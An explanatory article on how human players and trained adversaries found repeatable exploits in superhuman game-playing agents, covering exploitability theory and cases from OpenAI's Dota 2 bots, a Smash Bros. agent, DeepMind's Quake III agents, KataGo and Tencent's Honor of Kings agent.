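# How human players found exploits in superhuman game-playing AI

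## How a game agent is judged superhuman and what counts as an exploit

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess (1997), Go (2016) and the team video game Dota 2 (2019), among many other games. Researchers call such programs superhuman. Several of them later lost to people who had more time with them than the champions had, and who could repeat their wins. A program can be superhuman and still lose regularly to humans, mostly because a high score against the opponents it usually meets does not guarantee a high score against the opponent that is worst for it.

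### Agents, policies and self-play

An agent is a program that plays a game by choosing actions based on what it observes, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Because the policy outputs probabilities, it can choose different actions in the same situation. The paper's agent, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Its policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and the network picked an action on every fourth frame of the game.

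Most agents in this field learned by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The method needs no human games, and the opponent gets stronger as the agent improves. OpenAI Five, for example, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

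Developers usually stop changing the network when training ends. The resulting frozen agent can keep track of what has happened earlier in a game, but it carries nothing over to the next one. A trick that beats it will therefore keep working at the same rate in later games, whereas a human who fell for the trick would watch for it.

### Matches, win rates and ratings

The most visible evidence of an agent's strength is a win against a champion. OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. That is only two games, and Berner and colleagues wrote that such a win shows a very high level of skill but does not prove a broad understanding of what human players can come up with. A high win rate over many games is less likely to be luck. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five a few days later, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

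A rating condenses a player's results against many opponents into one number. Chess uses Elo, while Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time, use matchmaking rating (MMR). MMR goes up with a win and down with a loss, and the games use it to pair players of similar strength. OpenAI put an MMR of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of Dota players in 2019.

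*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents all of this evidence for an agent that plays an online strategy game on a grid, which makes its case more thorough than most. The agent came first in ten weekly standings in a row, won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The paper calls the agent "superhuman" based on these results together, though other researchers use different standards.

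Even so, these numbers are all relative. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results only rank agents against each other, and that the ranking can change depending on which agents are in the pool. The numbers are also averages over the strategies the opponents happened to try.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a measure that does not depend on who happened to turn up. Take a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Write u(π, σ) for the agent's average payoff when it uses policy π and its opponent uses σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes this number as small as possible, which is the same as scoring highest against that one fixed agent. The value of the game, v, is what the agent would get if both sides played perfectly:

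v = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

Exploitability is the distance between that value and the agent's result against its best response:

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ)

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives exploitability in this form for simple games. Timbers and colleagues average it over the two seats when the players have different roles. Exploitability is never negative. An agent with an exploitability of zero cannot lose on average to anyone in a game with equal seats, however long the opponent studies it.

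Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out completely. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Perfect play is to choose each throw a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Now suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Its opponents do as follows:

| Opponent's strategy | Rounds won | Rounds lost | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
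| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Even mix of all three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.1. No mixture can do better, because its result is an average of the first three rows.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who mixes evenly among the three throws plays perfectly, but its average score is zero whatever the agent does. That score can't reveal a flaw even in an agent that always throws rock. An opponent who always throws paper would beat that agent, but this is a poor strategy in general because anyone who noticed could throw scissors and win every round. A frozen agent doesn't adapt, so attacking one is much easier than building one that nobody can attack. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) makes this point about games with hidden information, where the attacker does not have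 to balance the probabilities of its own actions.

The same game shows why a high win rate puts no limit on exploitability. On a website where 99 out of 100 visitors always throw scissors, an agent that always throws rock wins at least 99% of its games. Its exploitability is still 1, the worst possible, because a player who always throws paper beats it every time. The win rate is an average over the visitors, while exploitability depends on the single strategy that does best against the agent, which few or none of the visitors may use. A 99% win rate shows only that at most 1% of the games were against opponents who always beat the agent. It doesn't measure how the agent would do against strategies that nobody tried.

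In a game the size of Go or Dota 2, nobody can calculate the exact best response to an opponent, so researchers approximate it. They keep the opponent fixed, which makes it part of the environment and turns the game into a one-player problem. Ordinary training methods can then search for the strategy that scores best. The true best response does at least as well as any strategy they find. A person who probes a fixed agent by hand is doing the same search with fewer games and more intuition.

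Such searches have found large weaknesses in strong agents. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, trained an opponent to beat ByteRL, an agent that plays Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI research. ByteRL had won a 2022 competition in that game by a large margin and had beaten a top-10 Chinese player of the commercial card game Hearthstone. The trained opponent won about 90% of games when the cards came from 32 fixed pools but only 54% with 1,024 pools, so the attack did not carry over fully to the whole game. In the Diplomacy study, a superhuman two-player agent lost 90.5% of its games to a trained exploiter, and 85.8% when it searched further before each move. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found that leading poker programs were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

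The cleanest comparison comes from *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026), which describes an agent that looks ahead before it plays. One version was about even with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their direct games. Rubin then ran the same attack on both, and its win rate settled at 90.1% against ByteRL and 61.9% against the other agent. The settings for the two measurements differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

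An agent's average-case strength is how well it scores against the opponents it usually meets, and matches, win rates and ratings mostly measure this. Its worst-case strength is how well it scores against the opponent that is worst for it, which is what exploitability measures. Neither measure is enough alone. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as an agent can be, yet the first is the better chess player. They differ in how hard it is to find a winning line against them, and Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring that too, for instance by how much training an attacker needs.

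### Luck, better play and exploits

A headline saying that a human has beaten a famous program can describe quite different events.

A single win against an agent may be luck. If each player has a 1-in-100 chance of winning a game, a thousand people who play once each will produce about ten winners, none of whom has discovered anything. The chance that a given player wins three games in a row is one in a million, so repeated wins are much stronger evidence. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, good play requires a lot of randomness, and competent players beat top players in single games more often than in chess. Small edges take many games to confirm. Rubin found that a win rate measured over 1,000 games could still be off by about 3 percentage points, and ran 10,000 to establish a 51.35% win rate over ByteRL.

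A lopsided score against one agent doesn't prove an exploit, because the winner may simply be better at the game. After OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 agent, Rerun, from scratch, and it eventually won over 98% of its games against the original. Rerun also learned by self-play, so it was probably stronger overall.

An exploit is a strategy that wins by using a specific weakness of one opponent rather than by playing the game better in general. To tell the two apart, researchers look for non-transitivity, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a policy only to beat one fixed opponent, the Go program KataGo, and called it an adversarial policy. It beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but lost to a human amateur, so its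 wins over KataGo did not come from general skill at Go.

KataGo is a very strong agent, but its results did not follow the mostly simple order that theory had led people to expect at that level. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies, but argued that the long cycles occur among fairly weak players and that cycles shrink as skill rises, like a spinning top narrowing towards its tip.

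When a human beats the agent, it is harder to tell whether an exploit was responsible, because a person who knows an exploit also has ordinary skill. The useful evidence is that the same people, or others who copy them, can win again at a rate far above the usual one. OpenAI Five lost 42 games in all, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and ten of those losses were to one team, whose wins may be an example. An exploit is more likely if the winners rank below players who lost, if the wins all go the same way, and if the plan would fail against a decent human.

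### What access people had

Whether anyone finds an exploit depends heavily on the conditions under which they play the agent. An agent with no known exploit may have none that people can use, or it may never have played anyone who had a good enough chance to look for one.

An exhibition match gives human players the least chance to find an exploit. The champions play a handful of games, often against an agent they have never seen, and anything they learn comes too late. After OG's loss, the team's player N0tail said in an interview quoted by the AI researcher Alex Irpan that OG would surely win at least one game out of five, and that with 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably", but OG never got the 50 games. A match can be designed to avoid this problem. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*) had Pim Niemeijer,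 the most decorated Stratego player ever, play their agent Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. They told him that it would not adapt to him and paid him extra for each win. He won once, drew four times and lost 15. This is evidence that Ataraxos is robust, though it comes from one person and 20 games.

A ranked ladder, the public system that matches players with opponents near their own rating, supplies far more opponents, but it may still prevent them from studying the agent. When the AI company DeepMind put its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar on the European ladder in 2019, the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that the agent would play anonymously, so players who opted in would not know which games were against it. Blizzard also kept the timing secret and said that several experimental versions would play. According to Packt Hub, the aim was to see AlphaStar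 against players' "usual mix of strategies". This is a fair way to measure average-case strength, but it makes exploits hard to find because players who don't know when they are facing an agent can't try a plan against it, watch it fail and try a variation. Ladder play doesn't have to be anonymous, however. The Generals.io agent played under two fixed accounts with public replays and did not change for two months. One of the two strongest humans played it 256 times and still won only about a quarter of the games.

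An open arena lets many people search for exploits at once. From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone knowingly and repeatedly play OpenAI Five, with a public leaderboard. Its stated aim was to learn how far the agent was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". Thousands of teams can try odd ideas in an arena, and only one idea has to work. Before it opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, gamers' term for a trick that wins if the opponent has no answer. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how its earlier one-on-one bot, which a professional had called "unbeatable", had already lost to several kinds of trick when visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against it by any means they liked. The weakness of an arena is its time limit, since a plan that takes two weeks to develop will not appear in four days.

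A frozen agent's opponents keep learning, so a highly exploitable bot may do well against people at first and badly later, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) warns. To check for this, the researchers trained an attacker and had expert players face copies of the bot repeatedly.

When anyone can download a program, players have no deadline for finding an exploit. They can play it in private for years, return to the same position as often as they like, and share what they find. They can also use a computer to search for exploits. Wang and colleagues had what they call gray-box access, meaning they could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not read the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of an agent has at least that much access. Training the researchers' adversarial policy took less than 14% of the computing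 power used to train KataGo, and human experts could then learn its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

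## Early cases in one-on-one Dota 2, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Quake III

In August 2017 OpenAI took an agent for one-on-one Dota 2 to The International, the game's yearly championship. The agent beat some of the best players in the world that week, but visitors who were not professionals then beat it at least fifty times. In the same period, people found a strange weakness in an agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, and DeepMind asked two testers to look for exploits in its agents for the shooting game Quake III Arena.

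### The rules of Dota 2 that matter here

Each player in Dota 2 controls a hero, a character with its own spells. Three paths called lanes connect the two bases, and towers along each lane fire at enemies who come close. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, regularly march down the lanes from both bases. They fight the creeps coming the other way, and neither side gets far until a player helps one of them. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Gold buys items, which can make a hero faster or tougher or let it heal, and experience raises the hero's level.

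One-on-one games are much shorter than team games because the first player to kill the opponent twice or destroy one tower wins (Peng, 2018, *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*). OpenAI's agent could play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, and its opponents had to use him too. One of his main weapons is the raze, an explosion on the ground that does a lot of damage but is hard to land.

### A week of matches against professionals

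The agent learned mostly by self-play. OpenAI kept training it during the tournament week, so its opponents faced different versions. These are the results that OpenAI reported:

| Date | Opponent | MMR | Games the agent won | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3 | 0 |
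| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 8,300 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the 9 August version | 8,300 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2 | 0 |

At the time, 99.99% of Dota 2 players had a matchmaking rating below 7,500. The agent won 27 of 30 games. The match against Dendi took place on the main stage.

The three players who faced the agent on 7 August agreed that Sumail, the top one-on-one player, would figure out how to beat it. Sumail lost six games in a row and called it unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version and won two games out of three, although Arteezy had lost all ten of his games the day before. The extra day of training may have made a large difference, or Sumail may have learned something from his six losses, but three games are too few to tell. On 11 August, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced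 that the agent had been undefeated over the past week against professionals including Sumail. This leaves out his two wins against the older version.

The agent had an advantage in any direct fight. It received distances and health as exact numbers and reacted in 67 milliseconds, according to a later OpenAI post (2018). Players who wanted to beat it therefore had good reason to look for ways to win without fighting it directly.

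### How visitors beat the agent

After the Dendi match, Dota 2's developer, Valve, offered 50 cosmetic outfits for Shadow Fiend to visitors who could beat the agent. htxt (2017) reported that all 50 were gone by the end of the night, and Dot Esports added that the winners were not professionals. This was probably the event at which visitors played the agent over 1,000 times. Fifty wins in 1,000 games would be a 5% win rate, but OpenAI did not publish the number of wins, and people may have kept winning after the prizes ran out. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three groups.

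Creep pulling is a way to beat the agent without fighting it. The player walks past the agent's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear, between the second and third towers of the lane. When a new group appears, the player provokes it and runs, and the creeps give chase instead of marching down the lane. The player repeats this with each new group until dozens of creeps are chasing one hero around the map. The player's own creeps then meet little resistance in the lane and gradually wear down the agent's tower. The tactic mostly takes knowledge, though the player also has to time the pulls and stay alive. One of the prize winners told other players that the general strategy was to win by taking the first tower, which is consistent with this tactic.

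Another exploit uses items bought at the start. Orb of Venom slows enemies the player hits, and Wind Lace makes its owner faster. Together they give the player a big speed advantage while both heroes are still at level 1, so the player can chase the agent down and get a quick first kill. The player then has to use the gold and experience from that kill to kill the agent once more. The exploit mainly requires knowing what to buy, though the second kill still takes some ordinary skill.

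The last exploit was to kill the agent at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time. OpenAI wrote that this took a lot of skill, and that several players with an MMR between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. It is the least convincing of the three exploits, since a human opponent hit by that many razes would probably die too. Still, these players ranked well below Arteezy, who had lost ten games out of ten. They may have succeeded because visitors could try as often as they liked, so a difficult attack that usually failed could still win them a prize.

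The Dota 2 personality SirActionSlacks tried and failed to distract the agent with couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes. But different people kept winning in the same few ways, which is good evidence that the wins were repeatable, even without a win rate for each exploit. Andreas Theodorou, a games AI researcher and experienced Dota player, told The Verge for *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games?* (2017) that the winning strategies would not have fazed a human opponent. That seems right for creep pulling, because a person who saw dozens of their own creeps leave the lane would defend the tower.

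### How OpenAI repaired weaknesses

Pajkatt found a weakness before the public event. In the game he won on 7 August, he bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view of its owner, and the owner can spend the charges to heal. Pajkatt baited the agent into a fight, healed himself with the wand and other items, and won. OpenAI wrote that the agent was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but that it had never played against someone with an early wand.

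This gap existed because the developers had limited the agent to a list of a few dozen item builds, or sets of purchases, and none of them included an early wand. Since the agent learned by self-play, its opponents in training never had an early wand either, and more self-play would not have changed that. OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the list and continued training.

By Thursday Sumail noticed that the agent had learned to cast its razes from outside the opponent's vision. This keeps the opponent's wand from gaining a charge, a game rule the developers hadn't known about. The new item build is a likely explanation for this habit, since avoiding wand charges matters more when opponents buy wands early, but OpenAI did not make that connection. It is less clear how well the repair worked, because Pajkatt had won only one game with the wand and OpenAI reported no rematch.

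Self-play could also remove a weakness without a human pointing it out. On the Wednesday, a new version kept losing health at the start of its games. The developers considered returning to an older version until they saw that the agent was baiting other versions of itself into attacking too eagerly. With more self-play, it learned to counter the bait. This worked because the trick had come up in the agent's own games, where the early wand could never have appeared.

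OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman replied to Theodorou that the agent would not fall for the visitors' strategies again once it had learned them. But the agent could learn them only through further training. OpenAI expected to be able to fix the three exploits in much the same way as Pajkatt's, but it did not report doing so and turned to the five-player game. OpenAI wrote that an agent in that game would have to handle "totally weird and wacky situations" that it had never seen.

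Adding one strategy at a time helps only after somebody has found it. OpenAI had also used a broader method, varying the training games at random. In March 2017 its first Dota 2 agent beat other programs but struggled against people. The early task was to chase and kill a hero on a small island without dying. According to Peng, humans escaped because they moved in ways the agent had not met in training. The developers began to randomize the heroes' health, speed and starting level for each training game, and sometimes made heroes unable to walk. The agent then began to beat humans.

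OpenAI later used the same method when a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one agent. The developers increased the random variation in training, and the player started to lose. This suggests that an agent can become harder to exploit without encountering the exploit in training. The evidence is weak because OpenAI did not report win rates, dates or the player's strategy. The agent was also improving quickly for other reasons, and OpenAI did not compare it with a version trained for just as long without the extra variation.

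### A Smash Bros. agent that knocked itself out

Irpan compared the Dota 2 agent with a Smash Bros. agent that could also beat professionals, but only with one character and on one stage. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) describe that agent in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, players score by knocking each other off a platform and out of bounds. The agent trained for two weeks against old versions of itself, and the researchers then took a copy to two major tournaments. In the results they list, the agent scored more knockouts than each of ten players ranked between 16th and 70th, 65 to 36 in total. It reacted in 33 milliseconds, while humans need more than 200.

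One player found that if they crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side, which counted as a knockout. The trick takes no timing or fighting skill, so anyone who has heard of it can do it. A human opponent would just walk over and hit the crouching player. The paper does not name the player or say how many games they won. It suggests that the agent had never encountered such a strategy because it had only played old copies of itself.

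Earlier in the same project, an agent trained with the same method had found a similar exploit against the game's built-in computer opponent, a program that did not learn. The agent moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a two-part attack. The first hit landed, but the second missed and carried the opponent off the stage, knocking it out.

The researchers responded by training six new networks, each with a different character, against one another for several days. These networks did not show the strange behaviour, possibly because they had met more varied opponents. The researchers then used them as fixed opponents for later networks, none of which found a similarly simple way to win. The researchers "tentatively" called the weakness resolved, and the caution is appropriate. The test was useful, but a human had found the crouch, and the paper does not mention any new tournament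 at which players could look for another trick.

### Quake III on fixed and changing maps

For a more deliberate test, DeepMind's researchers trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The map changed at random from game to game, so agents could not rely on memorising one.

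The agents did better than 40 people who had experience with such games but were not champions. On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. No all-human team beat an all-agent team in the tournament.

The researchers then asked two professional games testers to find a strategy that would exploit a fixed pair of agents. The testers could talk to each other and practise for as long as they needed. They began on a single complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. They mapped the routes the agents preferred and worked out how to carry the flag along other routes while directing each other. After six hours they were winning consistently. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that this result appeared only in a supplement to the 2019 *Science* article, whose main text gives a much less favourable figure for the humans.

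After twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25% and drew 6.3% of their games against the Quake III agents when the map changed every game, as it had in training. What they learned about the agents' routes on one map was useless on another. The attack on the card-game agent ByteRL also weakened when the conditions varied more. The Dota 2 and Smash Bros. agents always played on the same map or stage, so people who found a trick could use it in every game.

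Even on changing maps, the testers did better than the all-human teams in the tournament, which had won no games. The testers had not necessarily found a partial exploit. They were professionals who had practiced as a pair for hours and could talk to each other, while the tournament players had random teammates and were not allowed to communicate. The estimate may also be rough, because 25% wins and 6.3% draws could come from as few as 16 games, with four wins and one draw.

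The agents' quick reactions explain only part of the testers' difficulty. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up study of new agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. Testers who looked for exploits won 30% of their games against these slower agents, compared with 21% for strong players in general.

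## The OpenAI Five Arena and its results

OpenAI knew from 2017 that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one Dota 2 agent. In April 2019 it let the public play its five-player agent, OpenAI Five, to find out whether such strategies could beat it too. People won only 42 of 7,257 games, but a single team won ten of those, which is extremely unlikely to have been luck.

### The agent and its restricted game

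OpenAI Five was one neural network running in five copies, one for each hero on the team. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies received almost the same information, and an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled. Berner and colleagues used fixed scripts instead of the network to control the courier, to set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and to choose which items a hero kept in reserve.

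An earlier version of OpenAI Five lost both of its matches against professional teams at The International in 2018. OpenAI then kept training the agent until it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. According to OpenAI (2019), the new version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, though the games used updated rules that favoured the new one. It beat three professional teams 2–0 in private before beating the champions, OG, by the same score.

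All of this happened in a reduced version of Dota 2. The full game had 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five's version had 17. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25, but OpenAI Five's play with the added heroes didn't reach professional level in time for the OG match. The reduced version also left out four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have taken too much engineering work.

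There are 6,188 ways to choose a team of five from 17 heroes, and about 168 million ways from 117. The small pool also helped the agent before the game, when the two sides take turns picking heroes. Because 17 heroes can form only about 4.9 million pairs of opposing teams, OpenAI could calculate the agent's estimated chance of winning for every pair in advance. A program then made the picks that gave the agent the best estimated chance, assuming the strongest replies from the other side. Few of the human teams had ever practised with this pool.

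### An open test against a frozen agent

After losing, OG's players believed that the agent had flaws. One of them told The Register (2019) that in the first game they "just had to split them up and exploit their flaws". Irpan (2019) noted that N0tail thought the agent handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see) badly. But OG had only two games to act on these ideas.

The Arena gave other people more time to play against the agent. It was open for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April until just before midnight on Sunday. Anyone with an account on the gaming platform Steam could request a game, and a public leaderboard listed the results automatically. People could also play alongside copies of the agent, but the counts below exclude those games.

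OpenAI Five did not learn from the games it played during the Arena. While the event was running, its developers answered questions in a Reddit thread started by their colleague nadipity, and explained that they had exported the model a few days earlier. They said that training on the public's games would have made little difference anyway, because those games would have been far outnumbered by the millions played between bots.

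Every team therefore faced the same opponent, and teams repeated whatever had worked best, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. They also learned from each other. ONE Esports described Reddit threads and chat servers where players discussed the agent's weaknesses.

### What the 99.4% counts

OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams in the competitive mode. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. However, people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after hero selection. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often quit when they were losing, while the agent never quit. They added that a few people probably left for technical or personal reasons.

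Leaving out the abandoned games raises the human win rate from 0.58% to 1.02%. The second figure is probably too high, since most of the people who quit would have lost. The share of successful teams or players is a separate question from the share of games, though the numbers turn out to be similar:

| What is counted | Human successes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 42 wins | 7,257 | 0.58% |
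| Finished games only | 42 wins | 4,117 | 1.02% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 teams | 3,193 | 0.91% |
| Players who won at least once | 115 players | 15,019 | 0.77% |

People have often confused the number of games OpenAI Five won with the number of players or teams it beat. Berner and colleagues write in one place that it defeated 99.4% of human players, although they had measured games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* makes the same mistake in its title. It also gives the number of wins as 4,075, which leaves out the abandoned games and would make the win rate 99.0%. WIN.gg reported the 42 lost games as 42 winning teams.

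The shares are similar mainly because most teams played very few games. The average was 2.3. If the 29 successful teams had kept winning for another week, the share of games the agent lost would have risen, but the share of teams that had beaten it would have stayed at 0.91%.

The first human win took 459 games and a little over six hours. It went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a game that lasted 45 minutes. With a constant 0.58% chance of winning each game, the first human win would have taken 173 games on average, and the chance of it taking at least 459 would have been about 7%. Only three teams won in the agent's first 1,000 games. This may mean that people improved as they shared what they learned, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

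### Ten wins by one team

Suppose that every team had the same 0.58% chance of winning each game. The chance of winning ten particular games in a row would then be

0.0058^10 ≈ 4 × 10^−23,

or about 4 in 10^23. The streak could have started at almost any of the 7,257 games, but allowing for this only raises the chance to about 3 in 10^19.

This comparison makes luck look too unlikely, because the 0.58% includes beginners who had no real chance. A better comparison uses only the teams that won at least once. GamesBeat put their combined win rate at 24%, which means they played about 175 games. At that rate, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row is about 6 in 10 million, and the chance of such a streak occurring anywhere in 175 games is at most about 1 in 9,000. Even these figures overstate the chance of a lucky streak, because the 24% includes the ten wins themselves and leaves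 out every team that never won.

So the team with ten wins must have been much more likely to win than other successful teams. Even with a 74% chance in each game, it would have won ten in a row only 5% of the time. To have a 50% chance of winning ten in a row, it would have needed a win rate of about 93%.

Shorter streaks are much weaker evidence. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game wins three in a row about 1.4% of the time, so chance could easily produce one or two such streaks among the successful teams.

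The argument depends on the ten wins having been consecutive. One player spent nearly 30 hours in the Arena, more than anyone else, which is enough for about 40 games of ordinary length. Ten wins in 40 games would be a 25% win rate, about average for the successful teams. But three reports support a streak. ONE Esports says outright that the wins were consecutive, WIN.gg mentions winning streaks of "between three and ten games", and Engadget compares the team's ten wins with the three in a row that other teams managed.

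The reports differ on those other teams. Engadget counted three teams with three wins in a row, besides the one with ten. GamesBeat counted three teams with three wins in a row and four with two. WIN.gg mentioned only two teams with long streaks, including the one with ten.

If 29 teams won 42 games in total, only WIN.gg's version fits. After counting one win for each team, 13 wins remain. The team with ten wins accounts for nine of those, which leaves four for the other 28 teams, so at most two of them can have won three games. Engadget's version would require at least 44 wins, and GamesBeat's would require at least 43, even if its groups overlap as much as possible.

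The mismatch may come from how OpenAI counted teams. Twenty-nine teams of five have 145 places, but GamesBeat reported only 115 winning players, so some people probably won with more than one team. If OpenAI counted a group as a new team whenever it changed a player, one group's streak could be spread over several teams in the official count, which could explain the extra streaks. The mismatch doesn't affect the main result, since all the reports list one team with ten wins.

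Those ten losses were 0.14% of OpenAI Five's 7,257 games. Without them, its win rate would have been 99.56% instead of 99.42%, and no one could have told from either figure that one team had found a way to win repeatedly.

### Brockman's conclusion and the case against it

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that in the Arena "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that work against bots with hand-written rules. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

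The five-player agent was clearly harder to beat than the one-on-one agent of 2017. The players who won against it had an average MMR of 6,500, well above the 95th percentile. If there had been a trick that anyone could copy, weaker players would have used it too, as they did against the one-on-one agent.

Still, OpenAI had also asked whether people could reliably beat the agent by any other means, and Brockman's answer didn't cover that. The team with ten wins seems to have had a strategy that was hard to carry out but won reliably. According to ONE Esports, it used the same plan throughout, avoiding team fights and attacking where the agent wasn't defending. Brockman acknowledged on Twitter that the scripted parts of the agent were a weakness that more training would not remove.

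His hope for future systems is harder to justify from this evidence. Nobody found an easy exploit in 78 hours, but most teams gave up after two or three games. Even the successful teams played only about six on average, far fewer than the 50 N0tail had mentioned. OpenAI then closed the Arena for good because every update to Dota 2 would have required more training, and players could no longer continue the search.

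Results from a later agent suggest that a short match can make an AI look much stronger than a long one would. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon that won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The researchers also trained attackers against four of their agents, and each attacker ended up winning nearly every game.

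Other sceptics objected to the reduced game. In a Reddit discussion the writer gwern started about the OG match, one commenter pointed out that teams usually counter a group attack by sending fast heroes to destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes best suited to this were not among the 17. Another commenter argued that professionals had no reason to practise a version of Dota 2 that no tournament used, and that only a large prize would make them take it seriously.

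These are good reasons not to say that OpenAI Five had mastered Dota 2. They are weaker evidence on whether people could exploit it, because the small hero pool also helped attackers. The same heroes kept coming up, so a plan that worked once was more likely to work again. The testers who beat DeepMind's Quake III agents on one map had a similar advantage, and lost most of it when the maps changed. A larger pool would have given people more tools, but also more situations to learn.

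OpenAI's developers believed that adding the missing heroes was mostly a matter of time and engineering. When they tried training with about 80 heroes on a small scale, most of the heroes soon reached an MMR of roughly 3,000 to 5,000. This suggested to them that what the agent learned with some heroes carried over to others, though they said they hadn't fully validated this. The result is also little evidence about exploits, since the agent could learn to play a hero well and still be helpless against an opponent who used that hero in a particular way.

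Before the Arena opened, gwern suggested that if players around the world worked together and still could not drag the agent into a long game or beat it with some trick, it would be safe to conclude that it was very good. OpenAI Five was very hard for almost everyone to beat, and most players failed, but within four days one team was beating it reliably. More time and better incentives would probably have produced more such teams.

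### Tencent's larger test in Honor of Kings

A year later the Chinese company Tencent ran a public test that avoided several of these objections. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent for Honor of Kings, a five-against-five multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game similar to Dota 2. The agent could play 40 of the game's 101 heroes, with no restrictions on items.

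Professional teams played Tencent's agent first, in weekly matches over ten weeks. Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The teams won two of the 42 matches. Ye and colleagues calculated that the agent's true win rate against such teams was probably between 84% and 99%. Using the same method, they found that OpenAI Five's 8–0 record against professionals was too small a sample to rule out a true win rate as low as 63%.

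The public test ran from 1 to 5 May 2020. Only players at about the highest rank could enter, they could play as often as they liked, and those who won received a title and rewards in the game. The two tests compare as follows:

| | OpenAI Five Arena | Tencent's public test |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–21 April 2019 | 1–5 May 2020 |
| Who could play | Anyone | Players at about the highest rank |
| Heroes available | 17 of 117 | 40 of 101 |
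| Games | 7,257 | 642,047 |
| Games the agent lost | 42 | 14,767 |
| Share lost | 0.58% | 2.3% |

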